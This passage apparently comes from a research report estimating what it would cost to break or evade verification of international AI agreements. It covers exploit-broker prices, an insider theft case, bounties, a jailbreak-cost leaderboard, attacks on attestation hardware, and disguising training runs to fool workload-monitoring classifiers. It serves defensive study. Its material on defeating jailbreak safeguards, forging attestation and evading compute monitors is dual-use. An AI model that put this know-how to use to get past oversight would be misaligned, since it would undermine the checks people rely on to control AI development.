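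The highest public offers have risen. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, recorded that the American broker Zerodium was offering up to $2 million for an iPhone exploit and $2.5 million for an Android one. Crowdfense's 2024 list, also reported in SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*, went up to $7 million for iPhone and $5 million for Android. The top iPhone offer therefore grew by about 28% a year over five years, though this compares two different brokers. The rise was also uneven. Zerodium's 2019 iPhone offer had been cut by $500,000 while Android prices were rising, and the company seems to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

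The highest advertised price comes from Operation Zero, a Russian broker that in 2023 offered up to $20 million for exploits that would take over an iPhone or Android phone. At the time, Zerodium's listed prices went up to $2.5 million and Crowdfense's to $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said both companies probably paid more than their outdated lists suggested, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. But CPO Magazine pointed out that Operation Zero's offer was a range starting at $200,000, which was much closer to typical prices. In March 2025, Operation Zero was offering between $500,000 and $4 million for exploits against the messaging app Telegram, depending on how much of the device they took over (Paganini, 2025, *Zero-day broker Operation Zero offers up to $4 million for Telegram exploits*).

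Dowd warns against reading much into the "up to" in exploit prices. A buyer wants to know which phones the exploit works on, whether it can identify the phone before attacking, and whether the owner will notice anything. The top price is for an exploit with the best answer to every question, and Dowd says "nearly nothing they come across will actually live up to that". He also says that customers want an effect rather than a product. If a complete takeover of a phone becomes too expensive, an intelligence agency may settle for an exploit that copies one file. An evader would save money in the same way if it could alter one number in a monitoring device's report without taking full control of the device.

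Public price lists also miss much of the market. TrendAI notes that China once had open programmes for buying vulnerabilities, but that regulatory changes have hidden most of them from public view. The published prices therefore come mostly from markets that only one party to an agreement between the United States and China is likely to use.

### What buyers have paid

Records of completed sales are scarcer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists them separately from offers. One of the oldest comes from the security researcher Charlie Miller, who described in 2007 how he sold a Linux exploit to a US government agency. The agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. The highest offer was eight times the lowest, although the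 cost of developing the exploit was the same.

Sellers accepted well below their asking prices in some of the sales that the researcher Tsyrklevich extracted from the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which leaked in 2015. The price of a Windows exploit fell from $150,000 to $95,000, and that of an Adobe Reader exploit from $100,000 to $80,500. Hacking Team also bought Flash exploits for about $40,000 each on non-exclusive terms, so the seller could sell them again. One copy can then sell for less than the exploit cost to develop, which is a reason other than luck that the price may not be a ceiling on the development cost.

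### The Williams case

In the best-documented recent sale, Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero. Trenchant is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. Williams became its general manager in October 2024. In February 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

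The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. Much of the difference comes from how the buyer paid. According to court documents described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the buyer typically paid a first sum after confirming that the code worked and more if it kept working. The first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000, and one from December 2023 was for $2 million. The last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and the rest in two later payments. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

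These terms show that the buyer pays partly for upkeep, which is not visible from a single price. An exploit may stop working if the maker of the target patches the flaw or changes the software around it. An evader who has to deceive a monitor for the length of a training run would face the same expense.

The case also provides a rare check on advertised prices. According to the court documents, the $2 million contract was in line with a bounty that the buyer had publicly advertised three months earlier. In this case, then, the buyer did agree to pay about what it had advertised, although nobody outside the case knows how much of the $2 million Williams collected. The average of about $160,000 per component does not show that brokers pay a small fraction of what they promise, because the $20 million headline price was for a complete takeover of a phone and the court documents do not disclose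 what Williams's components targeted.

In his plea agreement, Williams admitted a loss of $35 million, the Department of Justice reported. Zero Day traces the figure to an FBI interview in which Williams estimated that two of the eight tools had cost Trenchant about that much. It probably refers to lost revenue. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but the court later set $10 million, on top of $1.3 million already ordered, Zero Day reported. The loss was about nine times what Williams received if we use the court's total, or 27 times if we use his estimate, but neither the total nor the estimate measures what the tools cost to develop.

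The nearest thing to one comes from Coruna, an iPhone hacking toolkit that Russian spies and Chinese criminals have used. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* reports that a founder of the security company iVerify estimates it took millions of dollars to develop, and that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant built at least part of it. Nobody has established how Coruna leaked, as Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes, so the leak may have nothing to do with Williams.

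The exact development cost is not known, but the case shows that buying code stolen by an insider can be far cheaper than developing it. Williams did not have years of engineers' salaries to recover, so the buyer only had to pay him enough to take the risk, which he did even while earning more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period. He copied the code from a network with no internet connection onto a portable drive. Trenchant learned of a leak only in October 2024, two and a half years after his first sale, and then had him oversee the investigation.

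Even if a careful estimate puts the cost of breaking a verification chip at tens of millions of dollars, the evader's cheapest route may be through an engineer at the chipmaker who knows how the signing keys get into the chips, or an inspector who knows which checks the auditors skip. The cost to evade has to include that route. Stolen methods can also spread, so a second evader may pay much less than the first. While still selling to Operation Zero, Williams learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold, and the US government says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

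### One iPhone, three costs

In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 to Azimuth, Dowd's company and later part of Trenchant, to unlock an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. The figure comes from a 2021 Washington Post report, which *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists as well-sourced journalism. Later that year Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, demonstrated another way into the same model, using cheap parts from ordinary electronics distributors. The phone limited the number of wrong passcodes and stored the count in a memory chip. Skorobogatov removed the chip, copied it, and restored the copy whenever the guesses ran out.

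The price of Skorobogatov's parts does not show what the FBI's purchase was worth. The $900,000 it paid was a price rather than the cost of developing the attack, and the FBI was in a hurry and had few sellers to choose from. Skorobogatov's parts were most of the material cost of repeating his attack on another phone, but their price excludes the development cost, which was months of skilled work to understand how the phone communicated with its memory. He did that work as research, so nobody was billed for it. The two attacks also used different methods, so his costs are not an estimate of Azimuth's.

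For a verifier, the difference between these costs matters more as the number of devices grows. Suppose an evader must defeat 10,000 chips. At $900,000 per device, the total would be $9 billion, which might deter anyone. If $900,000 is instead the fixed cost of developing the method, and each chip adds $500 in parts and labour, the total is $5.9 million. The case also shows that a price paid in March may be a poor guide to the cost of the cheapest method published by September.

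### An unclaimed bounty on a verification device

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is probably the closest thing to a verification layer that already has a bounty. Its servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and the phone sends its data only to servers that can attest that they are running software Apple has made public. When Apple opened the system to outside researchers in October 2024, it offered up to $1 million for taking full control of a server remotely, and $100,000 for getting one to run unattested code. Running unattested code is very close to what an evader would want from a chip under an AI agreement. But Apple gave researchers only a virtual version of the server to study, while the owner of a data centre under an agreement would have the chips themselves and years to take them apart.

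Bounties have also moved closer to broker prices. *What Is a Bug Worth?* reports that Apple raised its top reward for a complete chain of exploits to $2 million in 2025, which is 29% to 40% of what Crowdfense offers for iPhone exploits. That gap is smaller than the one Wang and colleagues describe, in which broker offers are orders of magnitude higher than bounties. A verification agency with a state's backing could pay more than either vendors or brokers.

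Suppose an agency offers $5 million to anyone who can extract the signing key from an AI chip, and two years pass without a claim. This is stronger evidence that the key is hard to extract if many capable people tried. Say the agency initially saw a 50% chance that some outside researcher could extract the key for less than the reward. If that were possible, and many good teams tried, there might be an 80% chance that one of them would claim the reward. The lack of a claim would then lower the agency's estimate from 50% to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If few teams had the chips or the equipment, and the chance of a claim was only 20%, the estimate would fall to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The agency should therefore record how many chips it gave out, to whom, and how long they worked, because without that record it can learn almost nothing from the lack of a claim.

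Even the 17% applies only to people who would have claimed the money. An unclaimed bounty makes it somewhat less likely that an easy method exists, and to that extent less likely that a state has one. It is almost no evidence about whether there is a method that takes $50 million and a laboratory of specialists. That is well above the reward, but a government could afford it. The bounty also doesn't cover routes that its rules exclude, such as bribing the chipmaker's staff or never declaring the chips.

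The verifier would learn much more if someone claimed the bounty. If a university team extracts the key and takes the $5 million, any state with similar skills can probably do the same for a similar sum, even if it would never have sold the method. The verifier would then know that attestation alone cannot stop an evader with that budget. If the flaw is in the silicon, the verifier would also have to decide what to do about every chip already installed.

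## How is the cost of an attack estimated when nobody sells one?

Brokers and bounties put prices on attacks against phones, browsers and operating systems, but no price list covers attacks on a network tap or the signing key of an AI chip. An analyst can estimate the cost of such an attack by adding up the labour, equipment and access it would take, by paying people to attack the device and recording their effort, or by inviting the public to try.

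### Counting labour, equipment and access

The best public data on labour come from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It covers 207 exploits, most of them for commercial software, that a single research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, collected between 2002 and 2016. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the group was probably about as skilled as a state's own team.

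For 159 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could measure how long BUSBY took to turn a newly found flaw into a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days, and the times ranged from one day to 955 days. BUSBY finished 71% of the exploits within a month, while 10% took more than 90 days.

BUSBY kept no record of the time it spent looking for flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals in the business and settled on an average of about a month. They put labour at about $805 per working day, based on a salary of $150,000 plus 40% in overheads. A month of searching and 22 days of development contain about 37 working days, so the labour for each exploit costs $29,915.

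This labour estimate is well below the $50,000 to $100,000 that, according to Ablon and Bogart, governments paid for most exploits. They attribute most of the price to scarcity and to what an exploit is worth to its buyer. But they acknowledge that their estimate also leaves out searches that found nothing. If three month-long searches fail for each one that succeeds, and each failure adds about $17,000, the labour behind one working exploit comes to about $82,000.

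Using the median also lowers the figure. Cost to break is an average, and a few very slow projects can pull an average far above the median. The distribution of development times that Ablon and Bogart chart implies a mean of at least 40 days, which would bring the labour cost to about $40,000 before counting any failures. But these are calendar days, and developers sometimes put a difficult exploit aside for months, so the longest times overstate the work.

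Ablon and Bogart warn against applying their results to collections unlike BUSBY's, partly because experienced developers reuse parts of earlier exploits, and an iPhone specialist will work faster on the next iPhone flaw than a newcomer would. Nobody has reusable exploit parts for a treaty monitor that does not yet exist.

Ablon and Bogart also list equipment and access as costs but do not price them. For a physical device, these could exceed the cost of labour. A hypothetical project to extract the key from an AI chip might employ four engineers for 18 months at $210,000 a year each, buy ten sample chips at $30,000 each, and spend $500,000 on laboratory time, for a total of about $2.1 million. If one such project in four succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $8.2 million, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. An analyst can get quotations for the salaries,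 chips and laboratory, but the one-in-four chance is a guess, and it affects the estimate more than any of those prices.

### Paying people to attack, or inviting them

Someone who hires attackers knows how many fail and can include the cost of those failures in the estimate. If a verification agency gives ten separate teams $200,000 each to break a monitoring device and two succeed, it has spent $2 million, so its estimate is $1 million per success.

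The result depends on whom the agency hires. Ten teams with similar training may all miss the same method, and each stops when its money runs out. *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems* (Lie and Satyanarayanan, 2007) proposed opening the test to everyone through public challenges. Makers of security products had run contests before, and the security experts Bruce Schneier and Eugene Spafford had criticised those contests as unfair. Each maker wrote its own rules, and the prizes were usually too small to attract skilled attackers.

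Lie and Satyanarayanan wanted one trusted, independent organisation to run all the challenges. A maker would submit its product with a scenario (what attackers may do and what counts as a break), a reward and a time period. The organisation's own experts would examine the product first, and the public challenge would go ahead only if they found no flaw. If the product survived, the organisation would certify the scenario, reward and period, with an expiry date a few years away. The maker would pay a fee smaller than the reward. The organisation would pay successful attackers out of the fees from all the other products, as an insurer pays claims out of premiums.

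Customers could then use the size of the reward and the length of the challenge to compare products that had faced the same scenario. Lie and Satyanarayanan admit that the relationship between either number and strength is unknown. A product that survives for ten months is probably not ten times as secure as one that survives for one month, and a $1 million reward may attract far more than ten times as many attackers as a $100,000 reward. The certificate also leaves out how many people tried and what they spent.

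A maker could also commit fraud by hiding a trapdoor in its product, telling a friend about it and splitting the reward. Lie and Satyanarayanan would limit new makers to small challenges until they had built a reputation. A verification agency would face a greater threat from a designer who hides a trapdoor on behalf of a government and never claims the reward. The device would survive the challenge, and its certificate would make the other side trust the device more.

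### A dollar figure for AI safeguards

The safeguards that should stop AI models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks are the clearest current example of an AI protection whose strength is measured in money. They are not a verification layer, but testers can attack them thousands of times at little expense and count every failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the test requests in one area of misuse.

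In July 2026 they tested the flagship models of four developers in five areas, with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 of the candidates at random from a pool of 67 known components, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The cost estimates are for the random search. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

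Its parts are easiest to follow with round, invented numbers:

- **Price per attempt.** *c* is the average price of sending the model one request, say $0.10.
- **Attempts per candidate.** The attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Only the survivors go on to a full test of 103 requests. *s* is the share that survive. If *s* is 10%, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts.
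- **Candidates tried.** *N* is the number of candidates in the pool and *W* the number expected to pass both tests. If 20 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker goes through 50 on average before finding one.
- **Correction for near-duplicates.** *R* is 1 if the successful candidates have no components in common beyond those that every candidate shares, and rises as they overlap. If the 20 successes amount to only ten distinct ideas, *R* is 2.

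The expected cost in this example is $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $175.

The full test is long because one success is weak evidence that a jailbreak works reliably. An attacker needs 103 requests to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the better one.

The correction for duplicates is more debatable. An attacker who draws at random from exactly this pool will find a first success just as quickly whether or not the 20 successes resemble each other. Similarity matters if the attacker has a somewhat different pool, because 20 variations on one idea could all be missing from it. *R* therefore roughly adjusts for attackers who don't have FAR.AI's list.

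Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for a blind attacker, who gives every candidate the full test without screening first. The table shows both estimates for Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), the two models on which they found universal jailbreaks.

| Area of misuse | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
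| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Breaking Grok's safeguards for chemical weapons costs a blind attacker $719 and a screening attacker $102. The safeguards are the same, so the sevenfold difference comes entirely from how the attacker organises the search. Across the table, screening cuts the cost of the attack by a factor of about 5 to 11. Cost to break therefore assumes the most efficient attacker.

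Other choices also change the dollar figures. With a stricter standard of proof, the full test needs more requests, and the figures rise roughly in proportion to that number. Timm and colleagues varied these choices one at a time, and the ranking of the models never changed. The ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two models, but a verifier comparing the cost of evasion with the evader's gain needs the dollar figures.

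Timm and colleagues say their figures are not absolute prices for attackers who lack their tools. An attacker who starts with nothing must also collect the components, write the software that combines them, and build a way to judge thousands of answers. The $102 is the cost of one more search once all of that is in place. Their automatic judge missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed, so a more accurate judge would probably lower the estimates.

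The attacker's skill makes a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the experienced tester's 500 candidates (77%) were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6.3%), a twelvefold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was about 26-fold. The random search represents a cheap, unskilled attack, as intended, but an evader who can hire one such tester has a far better pool of candidates to search.

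### The probability inside the cost

Neither search produced a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, or for the other two models in biology. So in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and area, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. For these, Timm and colleagues report ">$14.2k", a finite number they get from a standard statistical method called the rule of three.

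Let *p* be the chance that one trial succeeds. The chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* straight failures would be less than 5%, so a tester who has seen *n* straight failures can be 95% confident that *p* is no more than 3/*n*.

An upper bound on the success rate gives a lower bound on the cost of an attack. If each trial costs $20 and 1,500 trials have failed, the success rate is at most 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The expected cost of a success is then at least $20 / 0.002, or $10,000. The tester has spent $30,000 on these trials. The lower bound is always a third of what the tester spends, regardless of the number of trials or the price of each.

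The cost estimate therefore includes a probability, just as a detection rate does. A tester can run trials without waiting for a real evader, but the budget limits how many. To support a claim that an attack costs at least $100 million, a tester would have to spend $300 million on attacks and see them all fail. If every attack fails, the tester can be about 63% confident that an attack costs at least as much as the test did.

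Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k to find it". This floor applies to the average cost, so some lucky attackers will spend less. If the average is exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten will succeed before spending $1,500.

The entry is also safer to read as "none found" than as a price, because it is the same for every model and both kinds of attacker, even though a blind attacker spends 103 requests on each failed candidate and a screening attacker usually spends 8. The figure looks too high for Grok 4.5 in biology. Timm and colleagues report a simple average of $58 for each of the 63 jailbreaks they found on Grok by random search, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on that search in all five areas, and a third of that is about $1,200.

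### Whose attacks did the tester try?

The rule of three assumes the evader draws from the same pool of attacks as the tester, at the same cost per trial. The tester's failures are no evidence about a method outside that pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them thousands of times would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models. The 1,500 failures against Claude Fable 5 therefore support a floor only for attackers who use the simpler methods.

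Even within the pool, the trials may be less independent than they look. If the 1,500 failed trials at $20 each were 30 variations on each of 50 ideas, an evader might test only one variation of each idea. With no successes in 50 ideas, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/50, or 6%. At $20 per idea, the floor drops from $10,000 to $333, provided that one variation is enough to show whether an idea works. Timm and colleagues correct for duplicates among successes, but a tester who finds no successes needs to check the failures for duplicates too.

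For verification hardware, the pool of attacks tested depends mostly on what the testers are allowed to do to the device. If a team spends $3 million sending carefully chosen data through a network tap, its work can support a claim that attacks of that sort cost at least $1 million, but it provides no evidence about the cost of attacks that involve opening the case.

### Designing to a cost target

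Microsoft chose a cost that an attack on the Xbox One, its 2013 games console, should exceed, then designed the hardware to meet that target. Console makers sell their machines at a loss and earn their money from games, so pirated games could ruin them. The attacker owns the console and can open it, probe its wires and replace its parts, as the owner of a data centre could with AI chips.

The Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained the design in two talks in 2019. According to 3mdeb's conference report, *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the goal was to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. The designers trusted only the main processor and treated everything from the disk, the flash storage or even the working memory as possibly forged. They excluded attacks that need the tools chipmakers use to analyse their own products, assuming that no pirate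 would spend thousands of dollars on them. 3mdeb adds that Chen described one group that had bought several consoles, scraped the chip away layer by layer and defeated some of the protections that way.

That break didn't lead to piracy. In the abstract of his other talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) wrote that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had lasted close to six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating, longer than any earlier console.

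In 2026, more than 12 years after the Xbox One's release, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot called the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the attack gives complete control of the machine, and Gaasedelen says Microsoft cannot patch it because the flaw is in the silicon. He had to build new tools just to observe what the chip was doing. An abstract of his talk, Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*, describes every experiment as a "patient probe" of code that exposed almost no information about itself.

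Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the search took between roughly 100,000 and several million restarts of the console. Such a low success rate adds little to the cost of the attack, because a computer can restart a console unattended. At five seconds each, a million restarts take 58 days and cost little more than the electricity. The skilled work of deciding what to try and building the tools was probably the larger expense, but nobody has published a figure for it.

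It is therefore hard to say whether Microsoft missed its target. The $600 was a cost per pirate, and the attack so far works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. An ordinary owner may still need more than ten games' worth of money and effort to repeat the attack. If someone packages the method in a cheap add-on, the cost per console could fall well below $600, however much work Gaasedelen put into developing it.

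The long period without a break also shows that a run of failures can mislead. By 2025 an analyst could have cited more than a decade of failed public attempts as evidence of a very high cost to break, but those attempts did not include the one that worked.

Microsoft could ignore laboratory attacks because a pirate with one console would save only a few hundred dollars on games. But an evader can spread the cost of a laboratory attack over thousands of chips, so these are among the first attacks a verification chip's designer has to consider.

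## What would it cost to evade particular AI verification layers?

Researchers have published figures for the cost of defeating several kinds of AI verification, but the figures are in different units and most cover only part of the cost. As with bounties, a figure can be an upper bound on the cost, a lower bound, or a guess.

### Attestation

A verifier who relies on attestation has to trust both the AI chips and the general-purpose processor, usually from Intel or AMD, that controls them in each server. These processors offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas that run software the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor signs an attestation of what is running there with a key certified by its maker. Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's AI chips have a matching feature called Confidential Computing.

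TEEs appeal to verifiers because companies already use them. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) cites AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that use TEEs to convince users that the company cannot see their data. Verification might then need only a checklist on top of products that companies sell anyway. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that outsiders cannot easily audit the hardware.

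In 2025 academic researchers announced three attacks on TEEs. All three need physical access to the server, and the equipment for each is cheap:

- Battering RAM extracts protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham.
- WireTap extracts the key that SGX uses for attestation. The equipment consists of second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports.
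- TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer servers, also for less than $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe extracting attestation keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date.

TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for AI agreements. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected workloads. They do not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip, so an evader may not need to break the AI chip if the processor next to it is weaker.

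Intel and AMD had excluded such attacks from the start. Intel (2025) replied that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's notice about the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), takes the same position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix, for the same reason.

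Excluding physical attacks makes sense for ordinary customers, who rely on the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the machines. Under an AI agreement, however, the operator may be the attacker. Some recent designs for AI verification still exclude physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large models, does so and assumes that Nvidia's H100 hardware is trustworthy.

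Some attacks succeed even when the attacker has only the access that the makers assumed. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found a flaw, named Fabricked, that lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. The attack relies on firmware that the host already controls, so the host may not need to buy any equipment.

The equipment for TEE.fail cost at most $1,000, but that figure leaves out labour. The research had six authors. If each spent half a year on it, at the $210,000 a year in salary and overheads that Ablon and Bogart used for exploit developers, the labour cost $630,000. The real figure could be half or twice that, but the equipment would be a negligible part of the total either way.

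The estimate also omits the cost of repeating the extraction. One extracted key can sign false attestations for any machine, so an evader needs only one if the verifier is careless. A careful verifier would keep a register of processors and expect a separate identity from each. An evader with 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, would have to extract 1,250 keys. If each takes a technician two days at $805 a day, that adds about $2 million. Adding the $630,000 brings the total to about $260 per AI chip, less than 1% of the price of an H100. Even if this estimate is five times too low, breaking attestation on today's servers would add less than 5% to the cost of the chips.

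These sums are costs to break, and the cost to evade could be higher. KU Leuven researchers warn that someone with access to the server can carry out their attack without leaving a trace, but an evader would still have to work on 1,250 servers unnoticed by inspectors, cameras or staff. If the server rooms are sealed, working in them undetected might therefore cost more than the attack itself. Chuang and colleagues report that some services that depend on TEEs have started to check that a processor is in a secure location. This check protects the services from outsiders, but it helps a verifier only if the operator does not control that location.

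Earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed expensive laboratories. That figure was a valid upper limit, but the companies had treated it as a minimum, and it was at least 170 times what the equipment needed to cost.

Better hardware could raise the cost. Intel says that an integrity mode on its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes that tamper resistance should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should at least leave evidence when the opponent is a state. At $260 a chip for circumvention, current servers fail the test for companies if complying means giving up a valuable training run.

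### Workload monitoring

The most important distinction for workload monitoring is between training a model and inference (running a trained model). An agreement might prohibit large training runs but not restrict inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the broadest test so far, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They trained a classifier to recognise training from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, read once a second. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises for training runs, measured how many the classifier missed, and retrained it on the new examples. They developed 20 families of evasion strategies in total, and ran their workloads on nine GPU models from four generations.

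The classifier's overall accuracy was 98.2%. A real evader will probably try something new, so a more informative test for a treaty is to leave one family of evasion strategies out of the classifier's training and see whether it still detects them. Accuracy averaged 95.2% against new strategies by evaders who had not seen the classifier. It was at least 99.6% on strategies that spread training over several chips in one server.

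Evaders who could study the classifier did much better. Rahman and Tajdari tested two families of disguises built with that knowledge. Before the classifier was retrained on similar attacks, the most successful disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected 87% of one family and 43% of the other when each was held out of the training data.

An evader therefore has to pay for information as well as disguise. Rahman and Tajdari compare the informed evader to a developer who has infiltrated the agency and stolen its classifier. They call this a disaster scenario but do not estimate its cost. The Williams case suggests that an insider might sell the classifier for far less than it cost to develop. The evader would also need to know when the agency updates its classifier, because a stolen copy loses most of its value once the agency has trained the original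 against the resulting attacks.

These detection rates hold only if the evader cannot falsify the counters. If the evader owns the data centre, preventing falsification requires tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings. If forging the readings costs less than disguising the workload, an evader will forge them, however accurate the classifier is.

### The evasion penalty

Disguising a workload usually makes it slower. The evasion penalty is the share of computing power that an evader loses this way. An evader who loses a share *e* needs 1/(1 − *e*) times as many chips to finish in the same time, so a 50% penalty doubles the number of chips and a 75% penalty quadruples it. Unlike the cost of developing an attack, the cost of these extra chips grows with the size of the training run.

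Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguising training is economically "unviable at frontier scale", but they leave measuring how much performance an informed evader would lose to future work. Their argument rests on the physical demands of training, which takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. An evader can spread out the extra energy use or train less, but cannot avoid it.

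The cost of hiding training among inference depends on what else the evader's chips are doing. Some of the disguises tested would clearly be expensive, since they mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. If that ratio refers to chip time, only 1/21 of each chip's time is left for training at the highest ratio, and the evader needs 21 times as many chips to train at the same speed. The extra cost would be much smaller for a company that already serves millions of users, because it wants the inference done anyway. Hiding a slow training run among that work might add little expense, though the training would take longer.

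The paper comes closest to measuring cost in a test with a power meter at the wall. On one desktop computer, ordinary AI and scientific workloads drew 68–80 watts more than the graphics chip reported, while four kinds of disguised training drew 180–230 watts more. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an extra 130 watts would cost little more than $100 over a year, so the added power matters mainly because it could help a verifier detect the training.

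Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured how much disguising a training run slows it. They attached a current probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. The verifier would own the probe, so the evader could not falsify its readings in software. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on 17 open models and found speed penalties of 28.1% to 69.3% relative to undisguised training.

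With those penalties, an evader would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. For a run that needs 10,000 H100s, the extra chips would cost about $117 million to $677 million at $30,000 each. An evader who cannot get more chips would need 125 to 293 days to finish a 90-day run.

Even with these penalties, the disguises did not reliably evade detection. When tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, a classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule aimed at that disguise. The fourth disguise also trains only a small fraction of the model's parameters, so counting how much text it processes understates what the evader gives up.

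Gargiulo and Kulp's 28.1% is the cost of four particular attempts at disguise on one chip, with models far smaller than the largest. It isn't a lower bound on the cost to evade, because a better disguise might cost less, or an upper bound, because the disguises they tested mostly failed.

A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip, which would be intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied this option with simulated power data. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw has a rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

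Only one of the eight disguises they tried got past this method. In its strongest form, that disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but they still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. The disguise made training less effective, though it did not slow the chips down. In small experiments, the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality, or 1.9 to 3.7 times as much in total. This range overlaps with Gargiulo and Kulp's.

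This agreement between two methods is encouraging, but neither result comes from a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also looked only for synchronous training, in which all the chips keep to one schedule. Asynchronous training might leave no such rhythm, and their experiments do not show what it would cost.

### How much computing can a power meter miss?

An evader might also run more work than it declares. A power meter should help detect this, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a perfect meter could miss on an Nvidia A100, assuming the operator actually performs its declared work (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

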